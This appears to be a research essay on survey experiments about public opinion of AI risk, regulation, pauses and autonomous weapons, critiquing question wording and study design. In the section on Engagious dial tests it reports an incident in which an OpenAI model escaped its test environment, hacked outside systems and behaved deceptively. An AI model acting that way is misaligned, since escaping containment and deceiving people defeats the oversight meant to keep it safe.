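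The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people called the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. It also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and average support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were not significant.

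Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well because it made people more confident that regulation would work. This is plausible, since people have little reason to support a law they expect to fail. But the evidence comes from correlations with what people said they believed and felt after reading, so it is weaker than the comparison between the articles. There was also only one article of each type, so something other than tone may have made the difference. Johanna acknowledges testing too many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

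In another experiment, a warning changed people's expectations of AI much more than their support for regulation. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or no text. The text about harms lowered expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5 points.

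One reason for the difference may be that many people already wanted such rules. The control group's average support was 42 on the same scale, which left less room for an increase. People may also agree that AI is harmful without thinking this policy is the right answer.

The gap between opinion and action was even wider in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues on AI and jobs. Their pessimistic political statement raised the share of people who mentioned job losses when explaining their views on government intervention by 12.1 percentage points. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did.

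The results for specific policies in that study are harder to explain. Support for regulation, redistribution and education policies rose by similar, small amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the warning of job losses can't be the only cause. Perhaps hearing any politician talk about AI makes people think politicians should do something about it.

Making a threat sound closer may not help either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people told the technology was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. Menon and Zhang concluded that we can't assume more urgent warnings will build support for regulation or safety nets.

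Studies without a control group can give a very different impression. In the pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. As in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

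### Whether warnings are stronger than reassurances

The next table converts the results of three experiments to 100-point scales so that readers can compare them. A value of −13 means the average answer fell by 13% of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. The comparison is rough because a one-point change means more on a question where most people give similar answers.

| Experiment and outcome | Effect of warning | Effect of reassurance |
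|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues: support for AI | −2 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen: expected effects of AI | −13 | +7 |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen: support for developing AI | −11 | +4 |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen: importance of regulation | +4 | Not significant |
| Brodeur and colleagues: expected effect on the environment | −15 | +10 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: support for regulating AI companies | +3 | −2 (not significant) |
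| Brodeur and colleagues: support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | −3 | +8 |

Warnings had larger effects on most of these outcomes, but not on support for the subsidies. The positive text in that experiment described how AI can save energy in buildings, which was also the purpose of the subsidies, while the negative text was about AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the positive text had a larger effect on support for the subsidies. They think it might also explain why only the negative text changed expectations of AI's effect on humanity as a whole, lowering them by 10.5 points on the original 200-point scale. The positive text also made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, while the negative text had no significant effect on this.

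Zaller's formula gives another reason to be careful, because it predicts that people respond more to the kind of consideration they have less of. Someone with 6 worrying and 2 hopeful considerations has a 75% chance of giving a worried answer. Two more worrying ones would raise this to 80%, but two more hopeful ones would lower it to 60%. If Palm's respondents were already more worried than hopeful, as most Americans are in Pew's polls, reassurance should have moved them more than warnings did. But the warnings had the larger effect, so either respondents found them easier to believe or the negative article was better.

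An experiment can only compare particular texts, so it can't show that warnings in general are stronger than reassurances. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by writing several texts of each kind and first asking a separate group how convincing each one is. They can then compare warnings and reassurances that the group rated equally convincing.

Outside experiments, people usually hear both warnings and reassurances, and the effects could cancel out. In the 2020 study, average support after both sentences (2.55) was close to support after neither (2.50). In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, however, the balanced statement raised demand for political intervention by 4.0 points, while the average of the pessimistic and optimistic effects was about 2 points. This suggests that people gave more weight to the warnings, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The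 balanced statement also promised both to protect workers and to promote AI, so it gave people two reasons to want politicians to act.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of human extinction, because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about things unconnected to their own experience. They also note that Google users rarely searched for "AI extinction" even after prominent scientists warned about it. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the news covered suicides linked to chatbots.

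Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

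This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages but doesn't show whether any of them changes opinions, because there is no control group that answers questions about AI without reading a message first. Even the lowest-ranked message could be persuasive, and the highest-ranked one could just repeat what everyone already believes. People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a reason for political action. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

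Three messages per theme is also very few. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, considerably lowered the average for mental health. A different set of messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

Several studies cast doubt on the claim that people dismiss warnings about catastrophe. Such warnings raised perceived risk in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna. Readers of the "Doomsday" packet became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard raised its estimates of the risk. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article also slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them. If the article had made people want to avoid thinking about death, those intentions should have fallen.

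There is also no strong evidence that warnings about everyday harms mobilize people. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about jobs did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and Menon and Zhang found that job losses did not become more alarming when they were described as coming sooner. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that people find messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction when they see them side by side.

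A better test would randomly give people a warning about extinction, a warning about everyday harms or no warning, and then count how many take some real action. Hoes and Gilardi may already have run part of this test. In their first experiment, they compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about present harms and measured whether people supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development. Their article doesn't discuss the petition results, but the data are public.

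The same dispute divides people who work on AI safety, and for some of them persuasion isn't the main issue. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will bring far more people to protests than conversations about extinction. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination." A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew at most a couple of hundred people, according to the article.

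The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a broad movement might win a moratorium on data centers or a child safety law but drop extinction risk from its agenda. In his view, the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could damage both. Leicht could accept every finding in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and still reject its advice, because a survey experiment can show which message attracts more supporters but not what politicians will do with that support.

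### Who delivers the warning

In the experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. The attribution significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, preference for AI-enabled fridges. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the same expertise. The result is therefore weak evidence about messengers such as politicians or heads of AI companies, who might have a political or financial interest in the subject. In April 2026, Zhang compared a wider range of sources, including governments, AI companies and AI itself, among 635 Chinese adults in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, but the published dataset includes no analysis.

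Company leaders are unusual messengers because they are warning about their own products. Some people may find this especially convincing, since the warning could hurt the company's business. Others may suspect that it is advertising or an attempt to influence regulation.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservatives and liberals reacted to such warnings. In a dial test, people show how they feel about a message by turning a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026, and held a second round in August.

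The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups still supported the script's six safety policies, whether or not they had the worry about catastrophe that campaigners often try hardest to create.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three leaders with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked into outside systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. This would fit the argument that people need a concrete example, but here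 the example made them take catastrophe more seriously instead of replacing it as the topic.

The incident may not fully explain the change in reactions. The August script also described AI as "dehumanizing", where the July script had said that it makes people dumber, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. News in the weeks between the rounds, or differences between the participants, could also have changed the reactions. Participants were not randomly assigned to hear about the leaders or the incident, so the two rounds are not a controlled comparison. The summary also gives no group sizes or dial scores.

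Engagious's business is testing messages, so it has experience in finding wording that works, but it also has a reason to present clients with a clear winner. The same caution applies to its finding that a "techno-optimistic" script was weak. Participants didn't believe the script's promises about longer lives, food production and the economy, but a more modest script might have done better.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of the leaders' warning from that of the incident by randomly giving people the warning, an account of the incident, both or neither, all in the same week. With enough conservatives and liberals in each group, it could also show whether they respond differently to the leaders. Testing whether the leaders' names matter would require another group that reads the same warning without the names. The Institute for Family Studies asked voters about public figures'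 statements on AI without naming the speakers, but it had no version with the names, so it could not measure how much they would have changed the answers.

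## Choosing the policy alternatives a question offers

In nearly every poll, most Americans prefer some regulation of AI to none. But support for a particular policy can change by 40 points when the question offers a different alternative. People who want safety rules may choose a ban if the only other option is to leave AI companies alone, but reject it when the question also offers safety rules.

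### The same ban against two alternatives

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Mandatory standards, which the questionnaire called "regulatory guardrails", would require safety and security measures, including ones to stop AI from evading human control or helping people create bioweapons. A ban would make it illegal to build more powerful systems "for the time being", until research had proved they would be safe.

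The institute also asked three similar questions about data centers in people's own community.

| Options offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or mandatory standards | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a temporary ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Data centers without AI rules or no new data centers | 21% | 57% | 22% |
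| Data centers without AI rules or with them | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| No new data centers or data centers with AI rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the temporary ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The same people apparently answered both questions, since the published results give smaller group sizes only for background questions about voting. If so, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over mandatory standards.

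The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than they were calling for a ban. This is plausible, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. However, the question made the standards look especially attractive by describing them as preventing AI from escaping human control. Someone who believes they would work has little reason to want a ban. The institute notes in its report that supporters of regulation consider control an unsolved problem, but the question didn't mention any doubt.

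The questions also left out the drawbacks of regulation. According to the institute's report, its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of the three questions about bans and standards mentioned slower innovation or competition with China. The option of no regulation was presented with an obvious drawback and no benefit, so the 78% to 8% result shows support for standards over an unattractive alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports almost the same result from competitive Senate states (81% to 6%) and House districts (81% to 8%). Repeating the comparison shows that the result is reliable, but it can't reveal bias in the wording.

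### Two decisions in one question

Support for keeping data centers out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative also included rules for AI. It fell by about the same amount among Democrats (63% to 44%) and Republicans (49% to 29%).

These questions combined a decision about local construction with one about national AI policy. The proposed rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections, but not electricity prices, water use or noise. People who wanted both AI rules and no data center nearby couldn't say so. Some of them may have accepted the data center to get the rules, so the 19-point drop doesn't show that AI rules would make residents happier to live near a data center.

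The institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, says that a local data center wins "majority support once safety guardrails are attached". But only 47% chose a data center with guardrails when they could also choose to keep data centers out. The 73% figure came from a question in which both options allowed data centers, so opponents could only pick the version they disliked less or say "not sure".

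### What stayed the same

Across eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%, and respondents favored oversight by at least 5 to 2 each time. The institute calls these questions framings, but they also describe different policies. Support was 59% for government testing for national security risks and 71% for a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests. Respondents to both questions read that critics feared slower innovation and too much government influence, so those arguments probably don't explain the gap.

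The order of the questions might have affected answers about the bill. The national security item was the first AI question in the published list, and the question about the bill came 20 questions later. If respondents saw them in that order, they had read about losing control of AI, off switches and bans before they reached the bill.

Other pollsters find majorities for regulation too:

- YouGov (2026) found in spring that 75% of US adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less.
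- The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

This agreement matters because the AI Policy Institute has an interest in the result. It wrote its own questions and presents the answers to policymakers as evidence of an "AI safety majority". Its respondents also came from opt-in panels. In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and YouGov got similar results. But YouGov used the same wording and its panel is also opt-in, so the repeat mainly tested whether the institute's choice of panel had affected the results.

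It is much less certain which AI policy people prefer than that they want regulation in general. YouGov asked whether people supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, and 31% did, while 40% were opposed and 30% were unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 50% chose another option, letting states act until Congress passed a law. The two samples differ, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who supports national rules might accept blocking state laws in a yes/no question but prefer to let states act in the meantime if given that option.

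### "Regulation" and a regulatory agency

In November 2022, 82% of Americans in a Harris poll for the research organization MITRE supported regulating AI. Two months later, 55% told Monmouth University that they favored a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, and 41% were opposed. The difference does not by itself show that mentioning a government agency lowers support for regulation.

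Respondents to MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* could agree or disagree that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". The wording probably raised support by mentioning a benefit without naming a regulator, and the agree/disagree format probably raised it too.

A third poll complicates this explanation. That April, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 Americans a question very similar to Monmouth's for *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In their poll, 70% favored an FDA-like agency and 21% did not. Support was 15 points higher than in Monmouth's poll despite the similar wording, a difference more than half as large as the 27-point gap between the Harris and Monmouth polls.

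Greater pessimism about AI doesn't seem to explain the higher figure. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in Monmouth's. Those questions also differed, since Monmouth described AI as computers that can "think for themselves" and offered fewer answers. The polls used different samples, and news about AI changed quickly that spring. Given these differences, nobody can say how much the word "agency" reduces support. A pollster could measure this by randomly giving half of one sample the general statement and the other half the agency proposal.

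### Asking about a pause

In March 2023, an open letter called for developers to pause work on some large AI systems for at least six months. Several pollsters then asked Americans about the idea, giving them different amounts of context.

| Poll | Context in the question | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 69% |
| YouGov, mid-April | None | 58% |
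| YouGov, mid-April | Technology leaders want a pause | 61% |
| YouGov, mid-April | Arguments for and against | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 21 | Some technology leaders want a pause, others disagree | 51% |

When YouGov split a single sample among three versions of the question in mid-April, naming supporters raised support by only 3 points. Most of the 11-point gap between the first two rows therefore came from something other than naming supporters, such as the date, the sample or the rest of the questionnaire. Chance had little to do with the high April 3 figure, because YouGov (2023) asked that question of 20,810 adults.

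Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording explains its lower figure. It described "some" leaders as wanting a pause, without giving a large number, and included the opposing view. But 60% supported a pause in the YouGov version that also gave both sides. The answer options may have mattered more, because 20% of Rethink Priorities' respondents took a neutral position and another 4% said they didn't know. The neutral option can't account for the whole difference, though, because support among people who took a side was 67%, compared with 74% in YouGov's two-sided version.

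When a question offers no alternative to a policy, people's answers can depend on whether it asks about support or opposition. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The two figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have affected some people's answers.

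Only 49% in the same survey said AI was developing too fast, so at least 22% supported slowing it down without saying it was too fast. Some may have been unsure about the current speed and wanted to be careful. Others may have approved of a proposal that sounded responsible and had no stated downside. The survey also found 63% support for banning AI smarter than humans. The AI Policy Institute's temporary ban also got 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but we don't know how many AIMS respondents would have preferred safety standards.

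More detail doesn't always reduce support for a policy. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, the share who wanted to slow it was still 72%, but the share who wanted to speed it up rose to 15%. The extra text seems to have helped people without a clear position find a reason to favor speeding up.

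### Choosing between designs for regulation

Asking people to choose between two policies shows which one they prefer, but often not why. A conjoint experiment can help, because researchers randomly vary several features of a policy and measure how much each one affects people's choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

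Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- their purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation)
- who would develop them (governments or technology firms)
- where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

Before each set, people read a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks in that area.

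A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because about 43% of pairs had the same purpose on both sides, so choices between them could not show a preference. If people chose safety half the time in those pairs, they must have chosen it about 61% of the time in the others (0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 61 ≈ 56). Safety had a larger lead in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on opportunity, but that question also described the danger of cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Lundgren and Tallberg used short, parallel labels,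 and their main results include people who failed an attention check and may have clicked at random.

The results also varied by country. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and was not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, although 55% in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. These findings are compatible, because someone can support international standards and be just as happy with national ones.

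Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' approaches to AI differ from what citizens want. Their experiment supports this only broadly. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so people could not choose a ban, a pause or no regulation. The experiment also didn't measure how much innovation people would give up for a given gain in safety, which is often what governments disagree about.

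### A procedure for policy questions

To find out whether Americans support a two-year pause on building AI systems more powerful than today's, a researcher would first vary the alternatives to the pause. One randomly chosen group could choose between the pause and no new rules, another between the pause and mandatory safety standards, and a third among all three. The three-way question shows people's first choice, while the pairs show what they would accept if their favorite were unavailable. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* describes an earlier survey in which 80% chose mandated standards from four approaches ranging from a pause to free development.

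The researcher should describe the options fully, because labels can hide how similar they are. In that earlier survey, the standards would block each new model until a government board certified it. This would have much the same effect as a ban on any model that nobody could show to be safe.

Next, the researcher should tell a random half of each group the drawbacks of every option. A pause might delay new medicines or let Chinese companies catch up. Standards might raise prices and still fail to prevent an accident, and having no new rules might leave people unprotected. Asking supporters of each option whether its drawbacks are described fairly would help keep the text balanced.

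Responses depend on which option's drawbacks the question mentions. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 favored moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not say that the United States might fall behind. In the September 2026 Politico poll, which presented this as a risk of slowing down, people were split. However, people can still support a policy when told of its drawbacks. In 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities still favored the five regulatory proposals it tested.

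Testing three sets of alternatives, each with and without stated costs, requires six versions of the question. A sample of 3,000 would put 500 people in each version. Comparing two sets of alternatives would then involve 1,000 people per set, enough to detect a true difference of about 6 points with 80% power. With the same power, the survey could detect an overall effect of stating costs of about 5 points, but an effect within a single set would have to be about 9 points.

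Every version of the question should offer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Ortutay and Sanders report that in the later AP-NORC poll, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", leaving almost nobody undecided. The polls were about seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that without a "not sure" option, many undecided people say the pace is about right, which readers could mistake for satisfaction.

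Finally, the researcher should publish the wording and results of every version, in the order respondents saw them, and name the alternative whenever reporting a percentage. The report should say "63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation" rather than "63% support a ban," which omits the alternative respondents were offered. The AI Policy Institute published its full wording, so readers can check its press release against the questions.

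## Asking about autonomous weapons

Most Americans who have an opinion oppose autonomous weapons when a survey question gives no reason to support them. Many answer differently after reading that the weapons would make fewer mistakes than humans, protect American troops or match what other countries are building. Researchers have argued for years about which of these answers counts as public opinion, partly because a clause in the law of war invokes the "public conscience".

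### Carpenter's survey and the name "killer robots"

In April 2013, a group of nongovernmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a treaty against autonomous weapons. The next month, the political scientist Charli Carpenter had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about these weapons (*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, 2013). YouGov first told respondents that humans pilot drones remotely, then that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". Of the respondents, 55% opposed the trend toward using such weapons in war (39% strongly), 26% favored it and 18% were not sure. In a second question, 53% supported the campaign for a treaty and 19% opposed it.

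Some critics said the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was frightening people with its name. To test this, Carpenter randomly gave half the sample the terms "robotic weapons" and "fully autonomous weapons", and the other half "lethal robots" and "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The two halves gave almost the same answers. In the openDemocracy article *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*, Carpenter concludes that the machines themselves scare people, whatever they are called.

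The test can't quite support that conclusion, because the question about the weapons themselves never used the words "killer robots" and both versions began with the same plain description. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, point out that "killer" appeared only in the campaign's name, where people could easily overlook it. With 500 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is also about ±6 points, so the name could still have a small effect. A large effect is unlikely, though, which fits the other evidence that how AI is described matters more than what it is called.

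Carpenter found that opposition was higher among educated people and those who followed the news, and highest at both ends of the political spectrum. This looks like Zaller's mainstream pattern, in which attentive people of all parties pick up the same warnings. But people who follow the news may just be less likely to answer "not sure". Carpenter also reports that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Campaigners could easily overuse this finding, because only about half a percent of American adults are on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include five or six of them.

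The survey also asked people to explain their answers. Carpenter reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that opponents mostly gave moral reasons, such as a machine's lack of conscience and the danger to civilians. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Hardly any of them argued that the weapons might kill fewer foreign civilians, although some experts consider this the best argument for the weapons.

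Surveys in other countries have found similar opposition. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61% of respondents were opposed in 2018. Opposition was 52% in the United States and 60% in China, but 50% of respondents in India were in favor. By December 2020, 62% of respondents across 28 countries were opposed and 21% were in favor, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2020 survey.

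### Horowitz's experiment

The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that opposition would weaken once people heard the arguments governments were likely to make. In 2015 he asked a control group a question much like Carpenter's. In that group, 48% opposed the United States developing autonomous weapons, 38% supported it and 15% were unsure.

Opposition may have been lower in Horowitz's survey for several reasons. Carpenter asked about using the weapons, while Horowitz asked about developing them, and people can support developing a weapon without wanting it used. Horowitz also named the United States as the developer and used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) instead of a representative one.

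Other groups read the same question but were also told whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases or carry out attacks, and whether they would be more effective than other options. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary and concludes that opposition depends on context.

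Horowitz also found more support when people heard that other countries had the weapons. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that if adversaries were already developing and deploying them, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away". But higher support doesn't show that the qualms have gone, because people may still think the weapons are wrong and consider it worse to go without them when an enemy has them.

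### First reactions and reactions in context

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had led his respondents toward approval. The details he added gave reasons to want the weapons, and he told no group that the weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely. In her view, researchers should ask a plain question and let people supply the context by explaining their answers.

Horowitz replied that he had tested favorable arguments because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. If even those arguments had changed no one's mind, that would have been strong evidence that the opposition was firm. He expected unfavorable details to increase opposition and thought researchers should test them. He also noted that his details were not all favorable, since some of his groups read that the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives.

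His other defense was that people rarely form opinions on military technology in isolation. They hear about it from politicians, generals and campaigners, who all choose what to stress. Many respondents would have had only what Horowitz calls "non-attitudes", an idea Converse introduced in 1964, so a plain question would have recorded little more than their first reaction.

Carpenter also provided context in the question, telling every respondent that several nations were developing the weapons. Later studies found that this kind of information can raise support. Horowitz points out that the question also did not separate opposition to autonomous weapons from opposition to all weapons.

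Millar and Moon raise a different problem with adding context. They imagine a survey that asks whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People who don't know what a phased cyclotron is could still say yes because they want protection from terrorists. Similarly, people who approve of autonomous weapons that protect troops may just want troops protected. Mentioning enemies may also make people angry, and so more willing to use any weapon.

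A researcher can test whether a detail changes opinion about autonomy in particular by asking other randomly chosen groups about remote-controlled weapons, with and without the same detail. If, for example, mentioning troops raised support for autonomous weapons by 12 points and for remote-controlled weapons by 10, only 2 of the 12 points would be due to autonomy.

Carpenter's and Horowitz's results are compatible, as Horowitz says. Carpenter's survey shows how Americans reacted when they first read about the weapons, and Horowitz's experiment shows how they might react if they heard only the supporters' arguments. To predict opinion after a real debate, researchers would also need groups that read the arguments against the weapons and groups that read both sides.

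### The "public conscience" in the law of war

The dispute matters legally because of the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war and later in the protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, people in situations that existing treaties do not cover are still protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Supporters of a ban argue that autonomous weapons violate this clause because so many people find them abhorrent.

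Carpenter takes no side on how much legal weight the clause has, but argues that researchers can measure the public conscience if lawyers are going to appeal to it. She thinks the public conscience consists of moral beliefs, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them would be useful. On this view, people who accept the weapons to protect their own troops are expressing an interest rather than a moral belief, so their answers are little evidence of conscience.

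Horowitz answers that the clause does not limit conscience to moral beliefs of this kind, and that moral judgments can depend on consequences. Someone who changes sides on learning that a weapon would spare civilians may be following their conscience. He argues that opinion was still too easy to change for anyone to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the clause, but he does not claim to have measured the public conscience.

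Horowitz's argument is more convincing about consequences for civilians, but Carpenter's distinction still helps interpret his experiment. Protecting American troops and keeping up with rivals are mainly national interests, so a shift in opinion caused by either is weak evidence that people see nothing wrong with the weapons. A shift caused by information about civilian deaths would be more relevant to the clause.

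Polls can only be part of the legal case. Legal scholars disagree about how to apply the clause, according to Millar and Moon, and a survey of Americans doesn't show what people in other countries think. Even Human Rights Watch, which favors a ban and cites opinion polls, considers open letters and statements by experts a better guide to conscience because experts have thought about the issue more deeply.

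### Errors, responsibility and dignity

In the most informative experiment so far, people chose between two weapons that would do the same job. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, surveyed 999 Americans through Prolific in June 2022. Respondents read about a United Nations-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Its commander was about to attack a suspected training camp in a village, using either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose computer program did. Either drone might kill civilians by mistake.

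The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups, which read different things about that risk. Only 7% of the control group, which read no figures, chose the autonomous drone. The article gives the other main results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who did not, so in the control group they were 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Reading that both drones carried the same risk doubled the odds to about 0.15, which means about 13% of people chose the autonomous drone. The table converts the other results in the same way, so the percentages are approximate.

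| What people read about the risk of hitting civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| The same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the human-piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the human-piloted drone | About 66% |

A modest safety advantage for the autonomous drone changed the choices of almost half the sample. Increasing the advantage further made no significant difference, which suggests that about a third of people would reject the autonomous drone even if it were much safer.

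People also seem to assume that autonomous weapons make more mistakes than piloted ones. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents who read no figures put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Correcting this belief can't remove all the opposition, though, because about 87% still chose the human pilot when the risks were equal.

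*Algorithmic Aversion?* goes too far in concluding that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more reliable than human-operated ones. The survey had no option to call off the strike, so someone who hated both drones had to pick the one likely to kill fewer civilians. As with the AI Policy Institute's question about a temporary ban, the result depends on the alternatives offered. Many people who chose the safer drone might still vote for a treaty banning it. Respondents also had to accept the risk figures they were given, while in a real debate opponents would dispute the military's data.

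The fifth group, which was included to test concerns about responsibility, read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on this comparison is about ±7 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

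People do see a problem with responsibility when asked about it. In another sample of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone. This may be because a promise of accountability would not help the civilians in the village.

Some philosophers and campaigners object that a machine violates human dignity when it kills someone, because it can't understand what a life is worth. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants how much they agreed with three statements related to this idea. Those who agreed more were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, one statement, "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", is nearly the same as opposing autonomous weapons, so some relationship was bound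 to appear.

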